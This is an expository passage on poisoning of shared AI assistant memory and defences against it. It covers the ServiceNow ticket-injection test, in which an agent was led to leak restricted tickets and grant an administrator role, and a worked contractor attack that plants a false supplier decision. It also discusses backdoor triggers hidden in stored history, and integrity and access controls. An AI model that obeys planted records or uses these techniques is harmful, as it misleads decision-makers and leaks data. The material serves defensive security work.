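Security researchers call this kind of attack a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. A compiler there had permission to write to its own directory to record usage statistics. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file for its debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

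Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the customer, with no way to specify which it was using. His solution was to combine a file's name with the permission to write to it, in what he calls a capability. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and did not have one.

In the director's session, the director supplies the authority and the planted record supplies the target, such as a bank account. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes the same split in browser agents, where the authority comes from the user's login and the target from text on a web page. Tymshare's customer ran the compiler personally, but here the attacker is absent when the assistant acts, and the director who starts the task may not know that the record exists.

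Capabilities would help if the director chose the bank account, because the assistant could then pay only that account. They would help less if the director asked the assistant to pay a supplier without choosing the account, since the assistant might take the account number from the planted record.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists other differences from Hardy's case. A language model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Authority passes through a chain of people, agents and services. The attacker's request arrives inside ordinary content such as an email.

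One standard remedy doesn't work here. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an assistant for everyone's salaries. The employee can't open the personnel database but the assistant can, so it should act with the employee's permissions instead of its own. The paper defines a confused deputy attack by two conditions:

$$(s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{target}}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R$$

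Here $R$ lists who may access what. The first condition fails in the planted-record case because the director is allowed to make payments. A check of only the current user's permissions would therefore allow a payment to the attacker's account.

If shared history contains passwords, it can also give a junior user senior permissions without any attack. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) filled a shared store with 763 past logins from 99 simulated users. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the software retrieved someone else's login, but the agents rarely used it. When the researchers replaced the current user's login with another person's and presented it as the user's own record, seven models used the wrong account in 80% to 94% of runs.

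In a further comparison of otherwise identical notes, naming each login's owner cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. Naming the wrong owner brought back much of the misuse, so the label has to come from a source the company can verify. So and colleagues treat labelling as a second layer behind access control. A company that keeps passwords out of shared history avoids the problem altogether.

### Actions and judgement

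A senior user's assistant may be able to make payments, grant access to systems or send messages in that person's name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a hypothetical payment. A user asks an assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a request for money. The assistant passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the original task was only to read. The finance agent pays, using a valid login. The payment service can confirm which agent called it but can't trace the request back to the email.

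*The Agent Clicks Approve* points out that an approval granting access stays in force after the agent's session ends. Deleting the planted record later would not withdraw the approval.

Malicious context can also distort the senior user's judgement. The assistant might give the director a slanted summary, leave out an objection or report that a committee approved something it never discussed. This can happen even when the assistant has no tools, because the director is the one who makes the bad decision. Every permission check passes, and the logs record a genuine instruction from someone entitled to give it.

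Seniority can also weaken the remaining checks. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) observe that senior leaders can often override security controls and justify unusual access as a business need. Banerjee and Aarne are concerned about executives who abuse this power, but an honest executive with the wrong information can override the same controls.

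False records of approval can arise by accident. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated company workflows staffed by AI agents. In one workflow, a finance manager said in a meeting that they were inclined to support a discount, but the pricing committee had not approved it. As agents summarised the meeting and updated the sales records, some failed to keep the manager's opinion separate from the committee's decision. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email to the customer misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. An attacker could exploit this weakness by wording a personal opinion so that a summary is likely to record it as a decision.

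A planted record can also misrepresent what the senior person wants. Bu (2026), in *Is it my preference?*, tested posts in which one user's assistant quotes that user's preferences. Other people's assistants read the posts and recorded the preferences as their own users'. Attacks that used this error to influence the choice of a tool succeeded about 92% of the time across five memory systems and six models. A director might not question a recommendation that seems to be based on their own earlier preference.

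Bu measured assistants' choices, and the readers in Ma and colleagues' workflows were AI agents, so neither study shows how often an experienced director would accept a false summary.

### A contractor and a finance director

Suppose a contractor on a building project wants the company to hire Calder, a supplier run by a friend. The contractor can't choose suppliers or make payments, but does use the project's shared assistant. During an ordinary conversation about schedules, the contractor falsely tells the assistant that the team has settled on Calder and resolved its concerns about late deliveries. A month later, the finance director asks the same assistant which supplier to use.

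| Stage | What the contractor needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The assistant saves a note that the team chose Calder and resolved its concerns | Contractors can't write to shared history, the assistant doesn't save the claim, or the note identifies it as the contractor's opinion |
| Persist | The note is still there a month later | A colleague corrects it, or a later summary leaves it out |
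| Retrieve | The director's question brings the note into the context | The minutes of the real supplier review and other genuine records rank higher, or the director's assistant doesn't read project notes |
| Affect | The assistant recommends Calder and says the team agreed | The model notices that the minutes disagree, or tells the director who made the claim |
| Decision | The director accepts the recommendation | The director asks the project manager, reads the bids or needs a second signature |
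| Action | The assistant registers Calder and pays a deposit on the director's instruction | The assistant has no payment tool, or the payment system requires separate checks |

The contractor never asks the assistant to do anything for the director, so a filter for suspicious instructions has little to detect. If the assistant's note reads "The contractor says the team chose Calder," the director has a reason to check, but "the team chose Calder" looks like a settled fact. The assistant could drop the attribution on its own when it condenses the conversation.

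The contractor may already have succeeded by the decision stage, because the director could sign a contract with Calder by hand. Removing the assistant's payment tool would prevent the automatic deposit but not the bad contract.

Existing success rates cover only parts of this path. The end-to-end rates in *Hidden in Memory*, for example, come from an experiment that planted false memories through documents and had no human reader. The contractor's attack is more likely to succeed because the note closely matches the director's question, but a busy project's genuine records about suppliers make success less likely.

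### The ServiceNow test

The closest documented case involves ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to manage support tickets and other business records. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published tests that its researcher Aaron Costello had run on ServiceNow's AI agents. He created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read other people's. As that user, he wrote a ticket whose description contained instructions for any AI agent that read it.

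An administrator's account then ran an agent that reads and categorises tickets. The instructions led it to recruit a more powerful agent, which read a restricted ticket and copied the contents into the low-privilege user's ticket, where that user could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give the malicious user the administrator role and to send data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

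The attack worked because the agents, by default, use the permissions of the person who starts the interaction, not the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation. According to The Hacker News (2025), Costello found the attack alarming because it resulted from default settings, not a bug.

The administrator's agent read the malicious text directly from a business record. No assistant had saved it from a conversation or retrieved it from memory. The tests are therefore good evidence that text from a low-privilege user can direct an agent with an administrator's permissions, but they don't show whether the same text would survive being saved and retrieved. AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors such agents, gives no success rate. The attack also required the agents' tools to run without a person approving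 each action.

### What experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to have compared the effects of planting the same record for junior and senior users. The added risk from seniority is inferred from senior users' permissions rather than measured.

Ma and colleagues varied the rank of the person making a claim, not the rank of the later user. AI reviewers investigated a service failure after someone had wrongly blamed a vendor. They publicly repeated the false explanation in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern, and in 20.0% when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. A follow-up with 48 runs suggested that this power mattered more than the title, though the sample was too small to be sure. A junior attacker might therefore do better by making a planted record appear to come from someone senior, for example by forging a conversation turn.

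*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) tested whether a compromised agent with few privileges could influence one with more. In a chain of four agents, poisoned shared memory led to an unauthorised action in every undefended trial across 60 tasks. This supports the idea that planted text can move up a hierarchy. But the privileges belonged to the agents, and the study didn't compare human users of different ranks.

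Seniority could change both the chance that an attack succeeds, $p$, and the loss if it does, $L$:

$$\text{expected loss} = p \times L$$

A senior user's permissions are a reason to expect a larger $L$, but they don't determine $p$. A director may know less about a project's details than its staff and so miss a false claim. But large payments often need a second approval, and senior staff may use a separate assistant. A useful experiment would keep the planted record and the request the same and change only the later user's title and permissions. It would need to score advice and actions separately, because an assistant could refuse to make a payment and still recommend the wrong supplier.

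### Comparison with a secretly modified model

An attacker could also try to influence senior staff by tampering with the model itself. Banerjee and Aarne focus mainly on attackers who poison training data. Some of these attacks give a model a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. They also consider models with secret loyalties, which would pursue an attacker's interests in many situations without a trigger.

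| | Planted context | Secretly modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | Anyone whose text the assistant may save, including an ordinary user | Outsiders who poison public training data, or insiders with access to later training |
| Who it can affect | People whose sessions receive the planted record | Anyone who uses the model, or only those whose input contains the trigger |
| How to remove it | Delete the record and any copies in summaries or other notes | Retrain the model or replace it with a clean version |

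Outsiders can poison a model with few documents. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. But outsiders can't be sure that their text will get through the developer's filters or have the intended effect. Insiders have more control because they can study the filters and alter the private data that developers use in later stages of training. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation states the most likely attackers. A contractor who wants to influence one purchase would find it much easier to plant a note than to poison a model.

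A modified model can spread the harm much further, since many organisations may use it. Removing the fault is also harder, because developers often can't trace a model's behaviour to the training examples that caused it.

Checks on the model won't reveal planted context. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing a fingerprint of the running model with one from the approved version. The fingerprints would match in the Calder example because the contractor never changed the model.

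The two attacks could also work together. Banerjee and Aarne warn that someone could put a backdoor's trigger into the operator's standing instructions. A record planted in stored history could also carry the trigger, and the backdoored model would behave normally until a particular director's session retrieved that record. Deleting the record would stop the harmful behaviour in that session, but the backdoor would remain in the model and the attacker could plant the trigger again.

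## Controlling who can write to and read from shared history

A company can block many of these attacks by controlling whose text can reach whose sessions. The write function $W$ should save a person's text only to stores that person may write to, and the read function $R$ should return only records that the current user may receive.

### Separation by user, project and organisation

The simplest boundaries match those a company already has. The table shows who could still plant a record for a finance director under each boundary.

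| Where the boundary lies | Who can still plant a record for the director | What colleagues lose |
|---|---|---|
| Around the organisation | Anyone with an account, including contractors | Nothing inside the company |
| Around each project | Anyone on one of the director's projects | Lessons from other projects |
| Around each user | Only someone whose documents or messages the director's own assistant reads | All shared knowledge |

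*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that systems with several AI agents tend either to share all memory, which leaks private information, or to give each agent a closed store, which prevents agents from learning from one another. The survey suggests role-based permissions, so that a project manager's agent could read summaries of a developer's work but not the code itself.

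A channel's membership list also doesn't always show everyone who can influence what an assistant reads there. Claude Tag's workspace notes, described earlier, let people in a public Slack channel influence what the assistant reads in a private one. A company checking who has this influence needs to trace every route by which text can reach the assistant.

### Why the database has to enforce the limit

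One way to enforce a boundary is to give the model all the shared history, tell it who is asking and what the access rules are, and instruct it to use only what that person may see. *GateMem* (2026) measured how well this works in simulated shared assistants for hospitals, offices, universities and households, with about 13 people contributing to each history. In 727 tests, someone asked for information they weren't entitled to. The model failed a test if it revealed protected information, or if it neither refused to answer nor redacted its answer.

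The table shows results for GPT-5.4 with the full history, with ordinary retrieval, and with retrieval that accounts for the requester and the access rules. "Useful" is the share of legitimate questions that the assistant answered fully.

| Setting | Full history: violations | Full history: useful | Ordinary retrieval: violations | Ordinary retrieval: useful | Policy-aware retrieval: violations | Policy-aware retrieval: useful |
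|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 10.4% | 91.4% | 25.0% | 64.8% | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Office | 33.9% | 89.6% | 29.8% | 74.0% | 19.9% | 76.0% |
| Education | 12.8% | 85.6% | 12.8% | 32.8% | 9.4% | 22.2% |
| Household | 16.8% | 73.4% | 19.0% | 51.1% | 14.7% | 39.1% |

With the full history, GPT-5.4 broke the rules in a third of the office tests. Office requests are hard to judge because the person asking is often connected to the matter, for example as a colleague who delegated a task. Models can also leak private information while appearing to comply. In one medical test, a relative asked which of two kinds of chart a patient had, and an assistant confirmed the type in a supposedly redacted answer.

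Policy-aware retrieval led to fewer violations than ordinary retrieval in every setting, but it made the assistant less useful in all of them except the office. It works partly by showing the model the access rules, and the model still makes the final decision, so it is not a strict database filter.

These tests measured disclosure and didn't cover planted records, but a model that can't reliably withhold records from the wrong person probably can't reliably ignore planted ones either. A planted record can also include a reason to trust it, which the model reads alongside the instruction to ignore it. The model doesn't have to decide whether to trust a record that the database never returns.

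Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a research system from Microsoft that puts the limit in the search itself. Each record $m$ has an owner and a label, public or private. User $u$ may receive it only if

$$V(u, m) = \big(m \text{ is public}\big) \lor \big(m \text{ is private} \land \text{owner}(m) = u\big)$$

The database applies this condition before it ranks anything, so other people's private records are never candidates.

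The order in which the software searches and checks permissions affects which records a user receives. Suppose it first finds the ten closest records in the whole store and then removes from the results those the user may not see. If nine belong to another team, the user receives one record, even if the store holds twenty more that they could have read. An attacker in the other team could exploit this by planting records that take the places of genuine ones in the top ten, even though the software removes the planted records before they reach the user's context.

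Neo4j cautions against this kind of filtering in *Cross-agent memory sharing*, an undated guide for developers, saying that it can miss relevant results and does not create an access-control boundary. The company also explains that storing a user's identifier with a record does not make every search check it. One of Neo4j's own search functions accepts a session identifier but doesn't use it to filter the results. A developer who assumed this option separated conversations would be wrong, and testing with one user would not reveal the mistake.

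The filter also depends on a correct identifier. The software should take it from the user's login, not from the conversation or a value the model fills in, since planted text could influence either of the latter two.

### Who decides what is public

AIM's filter is strict, but it relies on labels chosen by a language model. The model is instructed to label team meetings, deadlines, announcements and shared resources as public, and personal preferences, individual schedules and health or financial data as private. In a test with 672 simulated interactions among 93 users, it chose the right label 96.0% of the time. If it labels a private record as public, the database will deliver that record to everyone.

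A planted record may reach other users even if the model labels it correctly. In the earlier example, the contractor told the assistant that the team had settled on Calder as a supplier. This looks like a team decision, so a model following AIM's instructions would probably label it public. Every user's assistant could then retrieve it.

Johnson and colleagues allow only the person who created a record to change or delete it. This prevents an attacker from rewriting other users' genuine records, but those users also can't correct the attacker's false ones. They would have to save a second record that contradicts the false one and hope the software retrieves both.

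AIM's ranking makes the timing important. Its final score is the average of two numbers, the record's relevance to the request and its recency, which runs from 0 for the oldest candidate to 1 for the newest:

$$s_{\text{final}} = \frac{s_{\text{rel}} + s_{\text{rec}}}{2}$$

A new record with a relevance of 0.5 scores 0.75, while the oldest candidate scores only 0.45 even with a relevance of 0.9. This preference for new records helps a colleague who promptly corrects a false claim, but it equally helps an attacker who writes just before the director is due to decide.

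### Biba's integrity model

The controls so far mainly protect secrets. In 1977 the computer scientist Kenneth Biba published a model for the opposite problem, in which unreliable information corrupts something more trusted. It gives every user, program and piece of data an integrity level, which represents how far others can trust it. If $i(s)$ is the level of a user or program $s$, and $i(o)$ is the level of a record $o$, the two main rules are

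$$s \text{ may read } o \text{ only if } i(o) \geq i(s), \qquad s \text{ may write } o \text{ only if } i(o) \leq i(s)$$

Nobody may read material that is less trusted than they are or write to material that is more trusted. Less trusted users can therefore read more trusted material but can't change it.

Applying the reading rule to shared history, with levels based on seniority, would stop the contractor's attack. The finance director's assistant could not retrieve the false note about Calder, however well the note's wording matched the question.

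The assistant also could not retrieve a junior site engineer's accurate report that Calder had delivered late three times. Junior staff often know most about the daily work, and a director usually needs their reports to make a good decision. If applied strictly, the rule would keep the assistant from reading outside email or a supplier's documents as well. Most companies would find such an assistant nearly useless for senior staff.

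Biba's rules also conflict with the usual rules for secrecy, under which people may not read material above their own clearance. If a company used the same ranking for both, only people of equal rank could share anything, because the integrity rules would stop the director from reading the contractor's notes and the secrecy rules would stop the contractor from reading the director's.

Some of this problem comes from using rank as a measure of trust. A company could instead give a high level to records that someone has checked and a low level to everything else. The engineer's report could then rise to the director's level after a project manager confirmed it. David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 model takes a similar approach to business data, which users can change only through approved procedures. But checking records takes work. An assistant may save hundreds of notes a week, and a reviewer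 in a hurry may approve them all.

A less strict version, the low water-mark rule, lets users read less trusted material but lowers their session's trust level when they do. The director could ask what the contractor had said about Calder, but the assistant could not write to trusted records for the rest of that session. Anything it saved, including a summary that mixed the contractor's claim with the official minutes, would have the contractor's trust level. This would keep the note from gaining authority when the assistant condensed it, but the director could still believe the note. A director who reads widely would also spend most sessions at the lowest level.

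### Permissions that change over time

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes finer permissions for companies whose staff use several specialised agents. Each user has a private store, and a shared store holds records that may help other people. The system keeps one list of the agents each user may call and another of the resources, such as databases and tools, that each agent may use. Both lists can change at any time.

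Every record also carries details that nobody can change later: when the system created it, which user contributed it, which agents helped produce it and which resources they used. When agent $a$ serves user $u$ at time $t$, the records that it may draw on are

$$M(u, a, t) = \{\, m : A(m) \subseteq A(u, t) \ \text{ and } \ R(m) \subseteq R(a, t) \,\}$$

Here $A(m)$ and $R(m)$ are the agents and resources that contributed to the record, $A(u,t)$ is the set of agents the user may call now, and $R(a,t)$ is the set of resources the current agent may use now. Suppose an analyst loses access to the finance agent on Friday. On Monday, the analyst's assistant can no longer retrieve anything the finance agent helped write, including records it could retrieve the week before. Nobody has to relabel the records, because the software checks the current lists at every read.

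The rule protects against disclosure but not against malicious writers. The system tracks who contributed each record, but the rule doesn't use that information. A contractor who is allowed to call the project agent can create a shared record that will be available to any user who passes the two tests.

A rule that gives senior staff access to more agents also exposes them to more planted text. If the director may call every agent that the contractor may call, the director can receive any shared record that the contractor can receive through those agents. In one experiment by Rezazadeh and colleagues, four simulated roles shared a memory, and only the Strategy Director could consult all the agents. Sharing had removed much of the repeated work by the time the director drew up final recommendations. But under this rule, any records that lower-ranking colleagues had planted through the agents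 could also have reached the director. Biba's rule, with levels based on rank, would have withheld those records.

The rule also allows a contractor's old records to reach others after the contractor's own access is removed. A company could prevent this by adding a third condition, that the later user's role must currently accept the contributor as a source. The framework could accommodate this condition because it lets administrators set their own read policies, but Rezazadeh and colleagues used a simpler policy that returned every permitted record unchanged.

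None of the three experiments included an attacker. The first gave five users full access to six agents that answered questions about news articles. Sharing memory cut the use of outside resources by up to 61%, while average accuracy stayed above 90%. The second used 200 invented business questions and measured only resource use, because the questions had no correct answers to check against. The third granted permissions and then withdrew them, and users reached only the agents and resources they were entitled to at the time. This is good evidence that the permission check works in small simulations, but not that the system resists poisoning.

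The software retrieves a fixed number of records from the user's own store and a separate number from the shared one, so even a large number of planted shared records can't push out the user's private ones. The write policy may also use a language model to anonymise records before saving them. This protects the contributor's privacy, but it could also remove the words the director would need to tell whose opinion a record contains.

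### Restricting who can write

To stop malicious writers, a company has to limit who can write to shared history as well as who can read it. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes shared workspaces with three roles. Owners control everything, stewards can edit the shared work and its task instructions, and viewers can ask questions and add their own data but can't change the workspace that others load. A colleague's edits stay in a draft, separate from the published version. The workspace also stores no conversation transcripts, so a viewer can't plant text simply by chatting.

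Making the contractor a viewer would keep the false claim about Calder out of the shared workspace. But many contractors need to edit the project's work, and the claim could still go in if this one were a steward. The company also loses any useful facts that viewers mention in conversation unless a steward adds them.

*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates who may write from which records should become shared and lasting. Someone with full permission to write can still contribute something false. The argument draws on the records of a single running system, so it is more a proposal for how to organise the decision about which records to share and keep than evidence that making it separately would stop an attack.

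### Grouping people by task

Companies don't always have clear records of who works on what, especially in a busy chat channel, so Patlan and colleagues tried to group users by task automatically. When a user first wrote to the assistant, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, classified the message as part of an existing task or the start of a new one. From then on, when responding to that user, the assistant received only the messages and tool results from the user's group.

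This cut the attack success rate to zero in all three environments. The table shows how GPT-4.1's success on ordinary tasks changed.

| Environment | Number of tasks | Without grouping | With grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 21 | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Workspace | 40 | 72.0% | 75.1% |
| Airline | 50 | 46.7% | 44.1% |

The changes in Workspace and Airline are each little more than one task, so they may be noise. The drop in Slack is about three tasks out of 21. Patlan and colleagues attribute the declines to sorting errors, which kept some users from seeing messages they needed.

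The zero result applies only to attackers in a different group from their victims. An attacker in the same group can still plant a rule, and the researchers left attacks aimed at a particular group for later work. Attackers could also manipulate the sorting, because a model groups users by reading what they write. An attacker who knows what the victims are working on could open with a message about it to get into their group. Someone with several accounts could try to join several groups, which is why the researchers also recommend proper user authentication and limits on the number of messages.

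If a company keeps membership lists for its projects, using them would be safer than asking a model to guess who belongs to each one. The lists still wouldn't stop the contractor in the Calder example, who is a member of the project.

### Contamination without an attacker

Permissions also do nothing about honest colleagues whose habits don't suit one another. In April 2026, Yang and colleagues measured how often one user's harmless convention spoils another user's result, a problem they call unintentional cross-user contamination. They distinguish three types:

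- Semantic contamination changes what the assistant takes a word to mean, as when it applies one user's definition of "last year" to everyone.
- Transformation contamination changes how it processes data, for example by rounding costs to the nearest whole number because an earlier user wanted that.
- Procedural contamination changes its method. It might count each patient once, following an earlier user's rule, when the later user wants the total number of visits.

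The researchers wrote 34 conventions and paired each with up to three later tasks on related subjects. All the tasks succeeded when the shared history was clean. They ran each pair three times on GPT-4o, using the Slack environment from the shared-thread experiments and the hospital-records agent EHRAgent with two clinical databases. The conventions changed the later results in 57% to 71% of runs.

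The researchers designed each convention to cause a mistake if the assistant reused it, and chose later tasks where this could happen, so that range does not estimate how often colleagues interfere with one another in a real company. In these tests, GPT-4o often failed to recognise when a convention applied only to the person who stated it.

In their remedy, a language model rewrites each interaction before the system saves it. The model keeps the request, the facts and the useful steps, and removes personal preferences, special definitions and local working methods. If it can't separate the two, the system saves nothing. The table shows contamination rates before and after the rewriting.

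| Type | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Transformation | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedural | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| Overall | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

The rewriting almost solved the problem in Slack, where the history consists of messages. Once the model had removed the sentence stating the convention, the assistant had nothing left to copy. EHRAgent's records also contain the code that answered the earlier question. The rewriting removed "round to the nearest whole number" from the text but left the rounding command in the code, which the assistant used as an example.

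Some conventions are easier to find in code than others. A rounding rule may be a single command, and a special definition may be a single condition in a database query. But a working method can shape the whole program, including which tables it combines and in what order, so there may be no single line to delete. This is consistent with the small improvement for procedural contamination in both clinical databases.

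Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the databases to their complexity. MIMIC-III queries use 2.7 tables on average, so the assistant relies more on old code than it does with eICU, and inherits more from it. This explanation fits the transformation results but not the semantic ones, where more contamination remained in eICU. However, each semantic figure for the clinical databases comes from only three conventions and at most 27 runs, so the semantic comparison is weak evidence.

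Contaminated results were often hard to notice. In eICU, nearly all the failures were wrong answers that looked normal. In MIMIC-III, 41% of failures produced no answer, so the user could at least tell that something had gone wrong.

The rewriting is a drawback for teams that share an assistant so that it will remember their conventions. A finance department may want every report to use the calendar year, but when one person states this rule, the model can't reliably distinguish it from a personal preference. A team could keep its agreed conventions in a separate list that only certain people can edit, and let the rewriting remove everything else.

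If an attacker presented a harmful rule as an ordinary convention, the rewriting might remove it for the same reason. But the study tested only harmless conventions, and an attacker could instead state a false claim as a fact, which the rewriting is supposed to keep.

Yang and colleagues suggest storing a cleaned description of the task instead of the code, and having the assistant write new code each time. This loses some of the efficiency of reusing an old solution. The suggestion would also be relevant to the shared workspaces with owners, stewards and viewers, which exclude transcripts but store generated code.

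Another approach is to check records when the software retrieves them. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) proposes a system that tracks conflicts between team and individual memories and prefers memories that are still valid under the team's current consensus. This could keep an outdated personal rule from overriding a newer team decision. It would help less against the contractor's note about Calder, which is presented as the team's decision.

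## Checking that stored history has not been altered

Permissions don't stop someone who breaks into the database or takes over the service that reads from it. An integrity check tests whether stored history still exactly matches what the system saved, so it can expose a forged turn or an edited record before the text reaches a model.

### From a hash to a chain

For example, a conversation might have three turns. The finance director from the earlier example asks whether Calder has passed its supplier review. The assistant answers that the review is still open, and the director puts the order on hold. An attacker with database access wants to change the second turn so that the assistant answers that Calder passed.

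A cryptographic hash function $H$ turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character produces a completely different value, and finding two texts with the same value is not feasible. The software can store $H(m_2)$ beside $m_2$, the text of the second turn. When it reloads the conversation, it calculates the hash again and compares the result with the stored value. The two values won't match if the attacker has changed the text but not the stored hash.

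An attacker who can write to the database can replace both the text and its hash, because anyone can calculate a hash. Giovanny and colleagues tried this 20 times against their own hash check, and it caught none of the attempts.

A keyed code, usually HMAC, prevents this by adding a secret key to the calculation. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid code for the altered text. A digital signature gives the same protection with two keys, a private one that creates signatures and a public one that only checks them. Signatures are better when outsiders need to verify a record, because anyone who can check a keyed code can also create one.

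Both methods depend on keeping the secret key apart from the stored history. A key stored in the same database adds almost no protection. An attacker who controls the service that signs records doesn't need to steal the key, since the service will sign whatever they submit.

Separate codes for each turn still leave the order unprotected. The attacker could delete the second turn along with its code, or replace it with a genuine answer about another supplier that did pass. Chaining prevents this by including the previous code in each new one:

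$$t_i = \text{HMAC}_k(i \,\|\, m_i \,\|\, t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_i$ is the code for turn $i$, and $\|$ means joining texts. If the attacker removes the second turn, the third no longer matches its code, because that code depends on $t_2$. The starting value $t_0$ can include the conversation's identifier, so the attacker can't swap in another whole conversation.

Removing the last turn is harder to notice, because the two that remain still form a valid chain. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), which proposes a chain of this kind for agents' memories, adds periodic checkpoints that authenticate the chain's length and contents. But an attacker could restore yesterday's copy of everything, including the checkpoint. That copy would pass the checks because all its codes are genuine, and it could bring back an approval that the director has since withdrawn. To detect the substitution, the software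 must record the latest state somewhere the attacker can't change, such as a separate service or the user's own device.

| Attacker's change | Separate hashes | Separate keyed codes | Keyed chain | Keyed chain with latest state recorded elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the second turn | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Edits the second turn and replaces its hash or code | Missed | Detected | Detected | Detected |
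| Removes the second turn | Missed | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Removes the third turn | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Restores yesterday's copy | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |

The check should run immediately before the software assembles the context, because an attacker can also change text on its way from the database. The software must then refuse to load any history that fails the check. In the design that Giovanny and colleagues tested, the software discards the altered history, restores the last clean copy and logs the event.

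Some changes are legitimate, such as when a memory system merges or shortens its notes, and the system has to authenticate each new version. The authentication code on a summary then shows that the system wrote it, but not that it accurately reflects the original notes.

### Verifiable Conversation Transcript

A single chain doesn't fit how people use assistants, because they regenerate answers, edit earlier questions, delete conversations and switch between a phone and a laptop. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Verifiable Conversation Transcript, a system designed to handle all of this.

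Its basic unit is an exchange, consisting of a user's question $Q$ and the assistant's answer $A$. Each exchange has a hash that also covers the model's settings, details of any attached files, the time and the hash of the previous exchange:

$$h = H(h_{\text{previous}} \,\|\, Q \,\|\, A \,\|\, \text{settings} \,\|\, \text{files} \,\|\, \text{time})$$

When a user regenerates an answer or edits a question, the chain splits into branches and the old version stays. The last hash in each branch covers everything before it.

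The system combines these final hashes in a Merkle tree, which hashes values in pairs until one remains. For four values, this last value, the root, is

$$r = H\big(H(a \,\|\, b) \,\|\, H(c \,\|\, d)\big)$$

Changing any of the four changes the root. Proving that $c$ belongs to the tree requires only $d$ and $H(a \,\|\, b)$, and such proofs stay short as the tree grows. Each conversation has a tree that combines its branches, and another tree combines the roots of all the user's conversations into an account root. The user's device and the provider both sign the account root, so neither can alter the history alone without detection.

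Deleting a conversation replaces its root with a hash of the old root, a deletion label and the time. The provider can then erase the text while the account keeps proof that a conversation existed and when the user deleted it.

Each device saves the last account root it verified. When the provider sends an update, it must prove that the new root follows from the saved one. If two devices extend the same conversation at the same time, the system keeps both versions as branches. To delete anything, however, a device must have the latest account state, and other devices must accept the deletion before they can add new messages.

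A dishonest provider could give a device an old copy of the history and deliver the missing messages later as if they were new. To prevent this, the device checks the date of each message. It rejects any message dated before its last request for an update but after the signed state it received in reply, because the provider should have included that message in the reply.

The provider could also show different histories to different devices, and this can go unnoticed until the devices compare their account roots directly. Xing and colleagues' test for outside auditors treats two different roots, each signed by both sides, as proof that the provider was dishonest. But the root changes with every message, so any two honest states from different times would wrongly count as proof. An auditor would also need to establish that neither state developed from the other.

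### What the transcript system costs

Xing and colleagues built a prototype in Python and timed it on one computer, repeating each test 50 times. The measurements exclude the model's processing, network delays and writing to disk. The short exchanges in the table contained about 41 bytes of placeholder text, and the long ones contained about 21 KB, mostly a 4 KB question and a 16 KB answer.

| Account | Time for an ordinary update | Time to merge changes from several devices | Added storage |
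|---|---|---|---|
| 20 conversations, short exchanges | 1.7–1.8 ms | 4.4 ms | 299% |
| 20 conversations, long exchanges | 8.5–9.1 ms | 58.3 ms | 0.9% |
| 100 conversations, short exchanges | 6.8–7.4 ms | 18.5 ms | About 300% |

The 0.9% figure applies only to the long exchanges. The hashes and signatures take up the same space however long the text is, so exchanges averaging 1 KB would need about 19% more storage, which is still manageable for text. The tests didn't cover years of use, during which old signatures and deletion records would accumulate. The delays are small compared with the seconds a model often takes to answer.

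The system is meant to provide evidence for courts and auditors. Xing and colleagues cite lawsuits against Character Technologies and OpenAI in which the plaintiffs submitted conversation records, and a criminal case in which an affidavit cited the defendant's questions to ChatGPT. Users can share selected exchanges with signatures from both sides, so a colleague who receives them could detect a forged turn. The colleague couldn't tell what the sender had left out, because the shared chain has no links to the rest of the conversation.

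Protecting a shared assistant would require further work because the design covers one person's account, not a memory bank that many people write to. It also authenticates exchanges but not the memories that software extracts from them.

### The coverage theorem

Giovanny and colleagues examined which attacks integrity checks can stop in principle. They divide attacks into three layers, according to what the attacker must be able to change:

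- The storage layer holds the saved history.
- The content layer holds retrieved documents, tool results and sources that the user cites.
- The instruction layer is the current prompt.

An attack belongs to the storage layer if making the saved history unchangeable would stop it, even if the attacker could still change everything else. The same test defines the other two layers. A hash check protects the storage layer. For the content layer, the software compares each item's provenance record with a list of expected sources. For the third layer, a filter looks for instructions that try to override the assistant's normal behaviour.

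The coverage theorem states that the first two checks block every attack in their own layers that needs only one change, and that they never flag clean history. The researchers argue that no filter for the instruction layer can catch every attack without also flagging legitimate instructions. A second theorem states that an attack assembled from several harmless pieces can pass all three defences.

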